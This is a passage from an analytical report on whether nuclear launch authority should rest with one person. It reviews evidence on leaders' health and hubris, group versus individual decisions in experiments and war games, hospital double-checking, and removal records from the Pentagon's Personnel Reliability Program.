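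Claims that a leader is mentally unfit are easy to make and hard to check. Smith, Bhugra and colleagues (2025), in *Mental incapacity in high office*, mention reports that Joe Biden's aides had concealed signs of his apparent cognitive decline, and controversial speculation about Donald Trump. They observe that such insights about political figures usually emerge only in retrospect or unofficially, or remain uncorroborated. Allen Frances, who chaired the task force for the fourth edition of the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, is a vocal critic of Trump but has rejected claims that Trump's behaviour was due to dementia or a personality disorder. He said such claims stigmatise people who are really ill and turn diagnosis into a political weapon.

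### Hubris syndrome

Davidson then worked with David Owen, a neurologist who served as British foreign secretary in the 1970s, on whether power itself might change people. Their 2009 paper in *Brain* proposed a "hubris syndrome", in which a person with no earlier disorder becomes overconfident, reckless and contemptuous of others after holding substantial power for years with few constraints. Owen (2011) noted that he had given up clinical medicine some forty years before defining the syndrome.

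Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs. Nine overlap with recognised personality disorders, and five, they thought, are peculiar to hubris syndrome:

- identifying so closely with the nation or organisation that the leader sees its interests and his own as identical
- speaking in the third person or using the royal "we"
- an unshakable belief that a court will vindicate them
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
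- a conviction of moral rightness that removes any need to consider practicality or cost

A person qualifies with three signs, as long as at least one comes from this list. This threshold is low. If a biographer could find each sign in one in five ordinary senior politicians, and the signs occurred independently, about 47% of those politicians would qualify. If each sign could be found in only one in ten, 13% would qualify.

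Owen and Davidson applied the list to British prime ministers and American presidents of the previous hundred years. Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, reports that they judged Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair to have developed hubris syndrome, and that George W. Bush was their only definite American case. They judged that Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major had led without it. Owen and Davidson warned against spreading such labels prematurely. They also classified the leaders knowing how each one's time in office had ended, and self-confidence looks more like a disorder after a war has gone badly. Of the leaders they judged to be affected, only Thatcher, Blair and Bush had nuclear weapons, and the conduct that Owen and Davidson cited did not include any nuclear decision.

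Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, argued for officially recognising the condition but found much of the necessary evidence missing. Psychiatrists normally check a new diagnosis by having several observers interview the same patients and comparing their conclusions, but leaders with hubris syndrome would refuse to take part. Nobody has systematically followed affected leaders either. Owen says the syndrome tends to fade as leaders lose power, while Selten cites anecdotal evidence that their lack of self-criticism often persists. According to the *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* on Owen's website, the psychiatrist Gerald Russell assessed the proposal in 2011 and thought the description might need more refinement before entering the official classifications.

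Selten's claim that leaders are at "ultra-high risk" after eight or ten years in office bears most directly on sole authority. He wants a worldwide ban on holding power for more than eight years. Quantitative support for a link between time in office and risk comes mainly from counting pronouns. Peter Garrard and colleagues found that Thatcher and Tony Blair said "we" more often, relative to "I", during the periods when they showed other signs of hubris. Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, repeated the analysis with 454 unscripted parliamentary remarks by the four Hungarian prime ministers who served between 1998 and 2018.

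Two of the four served more than one term. "We" and its variants made up 23% of Ferenc Gyurcsány's first-person pronouns in his first term and 54% in his second. Viktor Orbán's share rose from 42% to 57%. The study took these increases as a likely sign of growing hubris. But Orbán's second term came after eight years in opposition, when he was older and led a much larger majority. A prime minister defending a record may also say "we" simply to mean the government. If long tenure were the cause, Orbán's share should have kept rising, but it was 54% in his third term. The study also had no separate measure of hubris to compare with the pronouns, and the royal "we" is already one of the 14 signs.

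### Leaders and the candidates they defeated

None of these studies had a good comparison group. In *Do heads of government age more quickly?*, Olenski, Abola and Jena (2015) compared 279 elected leaders from 17 countries with 261 runners-up who never held the office. They used elections from 1722 to 2015 and measured how long each person lived after the last election they contested. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that leaders lived 2.7 years less. Jena gave the figure as 2.5 years in a WHYY interview, *Being a world leader may be hazardous to your health*, and said he suspected that stress and a lack of time for medical care explained the difference.

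Runners-up are a sensible comparison group because they are also ambitious, well-connected and healthy enough to campaign. Earlier researchers had found that holding office had no significant effect on the lifespan of American presidents. Olenski and colleagues attributed this to the small number of presidents and to their wealth and status, which would have led them to outlive the general public anyway (Medical Xpress, 2015). The same reasoning may explain the results of *Patterns of death in world leaders* (Pyenson, Cove and Brickfield, 1998), a Central Intelligence Agency study of 261 leaders who died between 1965 and 1996. The lifespans of those who died naturally matched the predictions of American life tables.

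A shorter life is only weak evidence of worse judgement. Most of the extra deaths in the comparison with runners-up came after the leaders had left office, when they could no longer order a launch. The sample also included only elected leaders, so it provides no evidence about unelected rulers such as Stalin or Mao.

### Hidden illness

Writers on the subject suggest that a long tenure might make a leader more dangerous because the leader grows old, hears fewer independent opinions, comes to rely on advisers chosen for loyalty, and may be able to hide an illness for years.

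Hidden illness is the best documented of these factors. In 1955, Dwight Eisenhower's doctor passed off his heart attack as a digestive upset. John F. Kennedy's aides lied about his Addison's disease. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, his administration concealed how badly he was hurt. All three episodes occurred in a first term, and Reagan had been president for only ten weeks, so a leader does not need decades in power to hide a serious health problem.

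A long tenure gives a concealed illness time to become serious, as happened in France. Doctors found prostate cancer in François Mitterrand in 1981, within months of his taking office. He had promised the public regular bulletins on his health, but they omitted the cancer, and the public learnt of it only in 1992, after an operation. His doctor, Claude Gubler, wrote in a book published after Mitterrand's death that by late 1994 the president could no longer carry out his duties. Gubler had treated him for years, but had also signed the misleading bulletins. Mitterrand stayed in office, with sole authority over the French nuclear forces, until his term ended in May 1995. The French constitution lets the Constitutional Council declare a president unable to serve, but only if the government asks it to, and a government that does not know the facts has no reason to ask.

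The Soviet Union had three seriously ill leaders in a row. According to Bratersky (2012), the Kremlin doctor Yevgeny Chazov wrote that it became harder and harder to maintain "even the appearance" of Brezhnev as an active and intelligent leader. Brezhnev had vascular disease that affected his speech, and died in November 1982 after 18 years in power. His successor, Andropov, had kidney failure within months of taking over. Andropov made his last public appearance in August 1983 and spent that autumn, one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, mostly in hospital. Brezhnev's ageing colleagues then chose Chernenko, who was already sick when he took over in February 1984 and died thirteen months later.

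Smith, Bhugra and colleagues expect cover-ups to be more likely in autocracies, where the press cannot ask questions. They cite Saparmurat Niyazov, president of Turkmenistan, whose personality cult and centralised authority ruled out any real domestic pressure over his increasingly erratic actions and public absences. Their expectation is plausible, but the cases are hard to count. Historians learn about American and French cover-ups because doctors publish accounts and archives open, whereas a successful cover-up in a closed state may never come to light.

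Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, explain why a sick leader has reason to hide the illness. In their theory, a leader stays in power by rewarding a group of essential supporters, called the winning coalition. Let h be the chance that the leader survives into the next period, and c the chance that a new leader would keep a given supporter. A loyal supporter then has a chance of h + (1 − h) × c of continuing to receive rewards, while one who defects to a successful rival has only c. If c is 10% and the leader is healthy (h = 100%), loyalty offers a 100% chance and defection 10%. If the leader has a 50% chance of dying, loyalty offers 55%, which halves its advantage over defection. The incentive to hide illness is strongest in autocracies, where the coalition is small and those left out of it lose most.

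Two researchers used obituaries to determine how more than a thousand leaders had died and whether the illness was a chronic one that insiders would have noticed. They scored how close each leader was to death in each year in office, giving 1 for the year of death, 1/2 for the year before, and lower scores for earlier years, down to zero when more than five years remained. Leaders close to death from chronic illness were much more likely to lose power, especially in states where the leader depended on a small coalition. The researchers could not observe who knew about an illness at the time, so they inferred it from the type of disease.

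That result is encouraging because it means colleagues do remove some dying autocrats, but how they do it is less encouraging. The table gives the paper's figures for leaders by size of winning coalition, on a scale from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest).

| Size of winning coalition | Average time in office | Died in office | Removed by irregular means, such as a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 years | 13% | 46% |
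| 0.25 | 4.5 years | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 years | 12% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 3.6 years | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.1 years | 3% | 1% |

The small difference in average tenure understates the gap, because a country spends most of its time under its longest-serving leaders. When the leaders in the table are weighted by time served, average total tenure is about 16 years in states with the smallest coalitions and under eight years in states with the largest. A sick nuclear-armed autocrat who fears a coup also has a reason to keep the launch codes and the most loyal officers close to him.

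Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also tested whether illness makes leaders govern badly, using economic growth as the measure. Growth rose under sick leaders, and they attribute this to extra spending to hold on to supporters. This is some of the only statistical evidence on how ill leaders perform, and it counts against the idea that illness generally ruins a government. Unlike a launch decision under sole authority, however, growth depends on ministries and markets that can carry on without the leader.

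### Age against experience

Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam's *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005) compared the ages of leaders around the world with the record of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. On the whole, older leaders were more likely to start and escalate disputes, even though young men commit most violent crime. The pattern weakened or reversed in autocracies where the ruler faced few checks, so the general result cannot be applied to ageing dictators.

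Autocrats are not especially old on average either. Democracies mostly choose older leaders and keep them for a shorter time. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, leaders in states with the smallest coalitions took office at 51 and left at 56, compared with 56 and 59 in states with the largest coalitions.

In *Does Experience Matter?* (2007), Philip Potter studied only American presidents and found that the United States was less likely to become involved in international crises the longer a president had been in office. Rivals' behaviour may partly explain this. Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco had argued in 2001 that democracies attract military challenges because their leaders are often inexperienced and challengers expect such leaders to give way. Kennedy's presidency fits this account at least as well as it fits the one based on his health. The Bay of Pigs invasion came in his third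 month and the Vienna summit in his fifth, though the missile crisis came in his twenty-first.

If new leaders are riskier, replacing leaders often adds a risk that the impairment estimates leave out. If the first year in office is twice as dangerous as any other, four-year terms raise the average risk by 25%, and thirty-year tenures raise it by about 3%. Using the earlier estimates that leaders are impaired for 2% of the time under four-year terms and 14% under thirty-year tenures, short terms are safer overall only if an impaired leader is nearly three times as dangerous as a healthy one. That seems likely enough for dementia or heavy drinking, but much less likely for heart disease or back pain.

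The later years of a presidency may look calmer in Potter's study partly because voters had already removed some of the crisis-prone presidents before a second term. Every extra year in office also makes a leader both older and more experienced, so a study that measures only one of these will pick up some of the effect of the other. Few presidents stay longer than eight years, so the American record can't show what happens after twenty.

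### Isolation and loyal advisers

The best evidence about advisers comes from comparing autocracies with one another. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks compared them using conflicts from the second half of the twentieth century. She classed a regime as personalist if one ruler dominated it, based on criteria such as whether high office depended on the ruler's personal favour and whether the ruler controlled the security services. Autocracies run by civilian parties whose senior members could punish the leader were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Personalist regimes and those run by groups of military officers were more likely to do so.

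In a later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks also found that personalist rulers lost more of the wars they started. This may be because their advisers told them what they wanted to hear, or because reckless people are better at seizing that kind of power. McDermott, who co-wrote the 2005 study of age, has since treated personalist leadership as a problem for nuclear deterrence in particular, in a presentation of *Psychology, Leaders and New deterrence Dilemmas* (2023).

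Weeks measured how much power rulers had over their colleagues rather than how long they had been in office, though the two often go together. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a new autocrat depends on whoever brought him to power, and replaces them over the years with people he trusts. Their figures on survival in office fit this argument. Autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose office in the first year, but the risk falls steadily for those who last, while it stays about the same for democratic leaders.

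Researchers could separate a leader's effect from the regime's by studying unexpected deaths. In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, reasoning that the timing of these deaths was close to random, and found that economic growth changed significantly when the leader did. In 2009, they compared successful and failed assassination attempts to see how replacing a leader affects war. A similar study of leaders who stayed in office after their health suddenly worsened would come much closer to measuring how illness affects decisions about using force.

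## Experiments on individuals, groups and launch decisions

Historians cannot compare how the same leader would handle the same crisis alone and with colleagues who must agree. Experiments come closer by giving the same problem to individuals and to groups. The results do not show that several people generally decide better than one. Groups were as biased as individuals about using force, and in the largest hospital trial a second checker prevented fewer than a third of errors. But experiments do give one strong reason to want a second person, since people refuse a bad instruction far more often when somebody else refuses first.

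None of the experiments used a head of state as a subject. Most used students, nurses or members of the public.

### Deciding alone against a countdown

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of a president's decision after a missile warning. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) described a session from the participant's point of view. The participant puts on goggles and sits at the president's desk. A siren sounds, and an officer leads them to an underground room. A voice reports that Russia has launched 299 missiles, probably at the American missile silos, and that about two million Americans will die. Another voice talks over it about an evacuation by helicopter. A general on a screen warns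 that the whole land-based missile force will be lost if the clock reaches zero.

A silent military aide then lays out three options on paper. A limited strike on Russian silos and major submarine and bomber bases would kill 5 to 15 million people, a full-scale version 10 to 25 million, and a strike that added the Russian leadership and war industries 30 to 45 million. None of the three sheets includes the option of not launching. Borger rejected all three and ordered retaliation only after missiles had landed and somebody had confirmed the attack was real.

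Borger's clock started at 15 minutes, as did the one in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022). In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles puts the time for the decision itself at seven or eight minutes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the team collected its data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Interviewers questioned the participants afterwards, and Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts in *Nuclear Biscuit* for other researchers to use.

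Most participants launched even though they had reason to think the warning might be false, but accounts of the proportion differ. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles puts the share who launched at two-thirds. Neither gives the number of participants, so a margin of error can't be calculated. Weiner thought some participants chose an option just to end the experience.

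The simulation ends without revealing whether the attack was real, so it measures how readily people launch on warning but not how often they are wrong. A supporter of launch on warning could argue that two-thirds of the participants did what a president is expected to do under American war plans. Each participant also decided alone, with scripted advisers, so the simulation cannot be used to compare individual and group decisions.

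The stress that participants felt in the Nuclear Biscuit was probably real. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006) tested whether people react to virtual suffering, using a version of Milgram's 1960s studies, in which an experimenter told subjects to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In the virtual version, subjects knew the victim was a computer-generated woman. Skin and heart measurements still showed arousal and stress, more so in subjects who could see and hear her. Two of those subjects emphasised the right answers as they read them out, to help her. But participants in the Nuclear Biscuit lose nothing by launching, and they can take the goggles off.

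### How casualty figures and listed options change the choice

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has long studied psychic numbing, the tendency of people's feelings not to grow in proportion to the number of victims. One death is vivid, but people hardly feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and two million unless they see the two figures side by side. Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions of this kind may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions.

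Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, paid 2,957 American adults to take part in online survey experiments in September and October 2024. One of the team, Daniel Post, had been a nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM. Participants read a mock news article about a ground war that Iran had started and the United States expected to win. They chose between continuing the war and ending it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the war continued and whether the bomb would kill 100,000 or two million civilians.

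When the article gave no figure for troop deaths, 13.8% of respondents chose the smaller strike and 14.8% the larger, although the larger would kill twenty times as many people. With 40,000 troops at risk, support rose to 50% for the smaller strike and 35.9% for the larger. Even with 100 soldiers at risk, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike. More respondents supported a strike that cut expected troop deaths from 8,000 to none than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, though each would save 8,000 soldiers.

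Later in the survey everyone chose again, this time with both strikes on the list alongside the ground war.

| Strike offered at first | Chose it over the ground war | Chose either strike once both were listed | Of these, the smaller strike | Of these, the larger strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose 12 percentage points once a smaller strike appeared beside it. The rise came mainly from 169 people who had preferred to continue the ground war, about a fifth of everyone in their half of the study with that preference. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, written before the study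 was published, described the result as a decoy effect, in which a bad option makes a similar but better one look attractive. The published figures do not support that description, because adding the worse strike to the better one, which is the true decoy test, changed total support by less than a percentage point.

American war plans offer a president this kind of graded list, and the Pentagon has said it is adding to the options. If leaders respond as the survey participants did, more small options would make nuclear use more likely. Leaving an option out may matter just as much. Weiner ran a survey experiment in which some people saw only nuclear strikes and others also saw an explicit choice not to launch. According to Scientific American, more people declined to launch when given that choice, and many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concluded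 that people under pressure do not think of refusing the whole list. Some participants may instead have assumed they had to choose one of the listed answers, a mistake that a president who knows the job is less likely to make. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose printing "do not launch" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes. This would have almost no downside, even if the effect on real leaders were small.

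The 2026 survey also found that more punitive people were more likely to choose the smaller strike. The researchers counted how many of eight punitive attitudes each respondent held, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer. About 10% of the least punitive third chose the smaller strike, compared with 47% of the most punitive third. Among Republicans, 43.5% chose it, compared with 20.6% of Democrats, but among the most punitive respondents the figure was 47% in both parties.

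Slovic's team concluded that the authority to use nuclear weapons should not rest with one person. Their experiment shows that an individual's choice is unstable, but it does not show that a group's would be more stable, since every participant answered alone. The choice was also easier than a real one, because respondents had no deadline, Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons, and respondents were told that the bomb would reduce troop deaths to zero.

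### Whether groups correct their members

In three large experiments published in 2022, Joshua Kertzer, Carly Wayne, Marcus Holmes and Brad LeVeck tested individuals and groups for biases that tend to push people towards conflict: taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss, assuming that an opponent intended any harm that occurred, and disliking an offer because a rival made it. Some participants decided alone, some in groups of equals, and some in groups with one member in charge, which is roughly the position of a president with advisers.

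The groups were as biased as the individuals, and neither group structure reduced the bias significantly. Diverse groups performed much like uniform ones but were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenged the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making". Based on the result, Kertzer thought group deliberation was unlikely to have curbed Vladimir Putin's appetite for risk after early failures in Ukraine.

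This is the best evidence for the section's question because it compares one person with several on the same problem. The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake and faced nothing like a missile warning. But there is no obvious reason why stress would make groups better at correcting a bias that all their members share. Each member received the same slanted description of the problem, much as the people approving a launch would share one briefing.

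Groups do better when a member can prove the answer to the others. In 2006 Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave code-breaking puzzles to 760 students. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of an equal number of people working separately, while pairs only matched the better of two individuals. Part of a launch decision is similar, because a technician who recognises a training tape on the warning system can demonstrate the mistake. Other parts depend on judgements that nobody can prove in ten minutes, such as whether an enemy will stop after a limited strike.

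Requiring two people to consent is also different from having them discuss the decision, and it can prevent launches even if neither person's judgement improves. If two people from the most punitive third of Slovic's sample decided separately, the chance that both would choose the smaller strike would be 22%, compared with 47% for one of them alone. If the second person came from the least punitive third, the chance that both would choose it would be about 5%. A president who appoints the second approver is likely to choose someone of similar outlook. Fewer launches are an improvement only if most of those prevented would have been unsound.

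The order in which people speak can undo some of the benefit. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist at Columbia Business School, argued in Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* that advisers are less likely to contradict a president who gives an opinion first. The psychologist David Weiss traced the point to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which students matched the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students repeated the error in about 37% of trials, but erred only a quarter as often when one actor gave the right answer. The actors were the students' equals, so a president's opinion would presumably carry more weight.

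Milgram found a similar effect in experiments where subjects were led to believe the stakes were much higher. In his standard version, 26 of 40 people continued to the strongest shock. When two actors sitting beside the subject refused to continue, only 4 of 40 subjects went that far. But when an actor pressed the switch and the subject had only a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Critics have argued that many subjects doubted the shocks were real. Such doubt would inflate obedience in every version, but it would not explain the gap between 4 and 37. Milgram's results suggest that an extra person in a launch chain helps if that person objects aloud, but may do harm if the extra role lets everyone feel less responsible.

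### Officials in war games

Psychologists disagree about how far these findings apply to a president. In one of Cerf's experiments, people pretended to be merchants bidding for unidentified fruit, and he considers the results relevant to nuclear risk. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decisions at Carnegie Mellon University, told Deccan Herald that he did not think one could go from there to "giving advice on the fate of the world". War games partly avoid this objection because real officials play them.

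In a 2018 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of 26 political-military games that American policymakers had played, mostly during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whether or not the opponent had them. Slovic's online respondents and the participants in the Nuclear Biscuit were more willing to use them. Officials may be more cautious than the public because they know more about the consequences.

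Another difference is that officials in the games usually played in teams and had hours or days to talk, whereas Weiner and Kütt's participants had minutes and nobody real to consult. The officials also had professional reputations to protect in front of colleagues, which may encourage caution, or at least the appearance of it. Because no official played the same game alone, Pauly's records cannot be used to separate the effect of experience from those of time and teamwork. The games are most informative about slow crises, in which a president has time to hold meetings.

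Teams did not always show restraint. In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a large game called Proud Prophet, in which the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, took part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, it escalated from limited nuclear strikes to general nuclear war. The team followed existing American strategy, and everyone went along with the shared plan.

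The evidence on officials includes almost nothing about presidents themselves and much more about the people who would advise them. Borger reported that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Carter had taken part in a realistic drill. Others attended table-top discussions or sent stand-ins. In the 1982 exercise Ivy League, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president.

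### Second checkers in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best controlled evidence on requiring a second person's agreement, because nurses give thousands of doses a day and researchers can count the mistakes. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. Alain Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this practice in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2020, including two randomised trials on wards and one in a simulated setting. They rated three of the studies as good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Across the studies, nurses did the required second check for between 52% and 97% of doses.

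In the older trial, on geriatric wards in Australia, Kruse and colleagues (1992) counted 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, a fall of 29%. The second nurse therefore missed about 71% of the first nurse's mistakes, a larger share than the handbook's formula gives for "high" dependence.

Results were better in a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues, who planted errors for 43 pairs of nurses to find. Nurses working alone spotted a wrong vial 54% of the time, and those with a second checker spotted it every time. For a dose miscalculated for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%. The sample was small, but the results support the expectation that a second person will catch a glaring error much more easily than a plausible one. A false missile warning that looks genuine is more like the miscalculated dose, which nurses missed two times out of three even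 with a second checker.

Johanna Westbrook, one of Koyama's co-authors, led a larger study, published in 2021, that helps explain the weak results on real wards. Observers at a children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently in only 36 of those cases, or 1%. In 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could steer the second, which the researchers called a primed check. Required checks had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, perhaps because they picked the doses they had doubts about, or because careful nurses ask for help more often.

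Nurses are trained professionals working with real patients, so the stakes in these studies are higher than in any of the nuclear experiments. But their task is routine, and they are not checking an answer that a chief executive has already announced. A defence secretary asked to confirm a president's order would be doing the strongest form of primed check. In an independent check, the second person would see the warning data and reach a view before learning what the president wanted, and would preferably be briefed by different officers.

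Independent checks take time. Double-checks in Westbrook's study took 6.4 minutes on average, and Blair's timeline gives the president about seven minutes to deliberate after the briefing. If missiles appear to be on their way, a second approver might therefore have time only for a primed check, which did little to reduce errors at the children's hospital. If a president orders a strike unprompted, the second person could spend hours examining the reasons for it.

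## Personnel records of the forces that handle nuclear weapons

Members of the American armed forces who work with nuclear weapons, or with the codes that release them, must first pass the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) or a matching standard for Air Force guards. The president faces no comparable screening. The Pentagon records how many people commanders remove from nuclear duty each year and why, and the figures for 1975 to 1990 are public. They show how often the screening let in people who later failed, but they are a much poorer guide to how many unreliable people were on duty.

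### Screening, watching and removal

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022) sets the rules and divides jobs into two classes. People in "critical" jobs have both access to weapons or codes and the knowledge to misuse them. They include missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders and the staff who handle launch codes. People in "controlled" jobs, such as armed guards, drivers and crane operators, have access without that knowledge. Clerks and cooks who do not work near weapons need no certification.

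Critical jobs require a Top Secret clearance, and controlled jobs require Secret. Medical staff read the candidate's health records. The commander reads the personnel file, looks for emotional stability, sound judgement and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and interviews the candidate. Everyone takes drug tests, and people in the most sensitive command posts also face random polygraph examinations. If a background investigation is running late, the commander can certify someone provisionally, but two provisionally certified people cannot form a team under the two-person rule.

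After that, the program depends on its members, who must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Failing to report a colleague can cast doubt on a member's own reliability. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires a drug test every calendar year and extends the duty to report to medical appointments by telephone or video. If a doctor prescribes a drug that could impair a member's decision-making, the commander must be told immediately.

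Commanders can suspend a person for three months at a time, up to a year, while they investigate a problem. Decertification, which removes the person for good unless a higher authority later reinstates them, needs a second official's approval and goes on the permanent record. Commanders must decertify anyone for drug dealing, severe addiction, failed treatment for alcohol problems, loss of a security clearance, or ever having taken a drug that can cause flashbacks. For other problems, such as debt, crime, sexual harassment or mental illness, they consider the person as a whole before deciding. They must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behaviour until a mental health assessment.

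The manual makes the commander solely accountable for these judgements. The commander also has to fill the shifts, and this conflict of interest has recurred throughout the program's history.

### The removal figures from 1975 to 1990

Herbert Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford University, collected the Pentagon's annual reports. His *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) covers the years to 1984, and his *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) continues the series to 1990.

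| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1988 | 82,736 | 2,294 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Commanders removed about 66,000 people over the sixteen years. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, mental, physical or character traits for 20%, court martial or contempt for the law for 16%, poor attitude for 15%, alcohol for about 11% and negligence for 8%. The program shrank by almost half because the United States had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and replaced some guards with alarms.

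Abrams attributed the fall in the removal rate mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces adopted in 1981. The rate did not drop until 1984, but surveys support his explanation. The share of service members aged 18 to 25 who had used drugs in the previous month fell from nearly 40% in 1980 to 14% in 1985. He found no evidence that the removal rate fell because commanders were looking less hard for problems.

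Drug testing cannot explain the whole fall in removals, though. Psychiatric and behavioural problems caused 24% of removals in 1975 and 27% in 1990, but because total removals fell, the proportion of the workforce that commanders removed on those grounds each year dropped from about 1.0% to 0.8%. Better initial screening or less vigilance might account for that drop.

### How many unreliable people were on duty

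Abrams concluded from the 1990 figure that there were, on average, "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time. That does not follow, because the 1,900 were people whom commanders removed over a whole year. The number on duty at any moment depends on how long each person had been unreliable before being removed. If the average delay was three months, about 475 such people were on duty at once, and if it was three years, about 5,700. Abrams's figure is right only if the delay averaged a year, and even then it leaves out everyone who was never caught.

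"Unstable" is too strong a word for many of the 1,900 people who lost their certification, because only about 510 lost it over psychiatric or behavioural problems. The others included people with a poor attitude to the work or a conviction for something they did off duty.

Later evidence suggests that many removals were for temporary reasons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described an Air Force review of 3,167 guards whom the service had earlier decertified or turned down. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), 2,628 of them, or 83%, regained their eligibility in 2016. Some may have recovered from an injury, for instance. The 83% figure probably makes the group look more reliable than it was, because the worst cases had presumably already left the service and the Air Force was short of guards.

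Removals clearly missed many drug users. In a 1980 survey of more than 15,000 service members, 27% had used drugs in the past month. Commanders of nuclear units were then removing about 1.5% of their people a year for drug abuse, or some 1,700. Even if nuclear personnel used drugs at only a fifth of the general rate, about 6,000 of them would have been users. The gap must have narrowed as testing spread, since by 1988 only 9% of service members reported any drug use in the previous twelve months.

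Everyone whom commanders removed had first passed the screening. At the 1990 rate, about one person in nine would lose certification during a four-year tour.

### The Bangor cases

Colleagues see far more of a person than a commander does, but at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state some of them did not report what they saw. The base had some 1,700 nuclear weapons and about 5,000 servicemen, 1,024 of them certified. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself while on guard in a watchtower. For weeks he had talked of killing himself, pushed a needle and thread through the skin of his arms and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. Any of this would have led to his decertification if someone had reported it.

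A year later Shyam Drizpaul, a 23-year-old technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot two crewmates dead, killed a pawnshop clerk while trying to get another pistol, and then killed himself. Navy investigators found that people around him knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called this a "significant lapse in security". A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed the official account and argued that Drizpaul had himself been murdered.

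Two other cases fit this pattern less well. Tommy Metcalf, a technician on the submarine *Alaska*, suffocated an elderly couple in July 1989, and the Navy reportedly found no fault in how it had screened him. William Pawlyk, a reserve commander who had served on a missile submarine, stabbed two people to death that summer. Abrams mentions no missed warnings in his case.

Metcalf and Drizpaul both held critical posts in fire control, the job of preparing missiles for launch. Neither could have fired a missile alone, and nothing suggests that either wanted to. The cases are better evidence about reporting than about launches. Abrams had warned in 1986 that "inertia, camaraderie, and peer pressure" might stop people from judging each other honestly.

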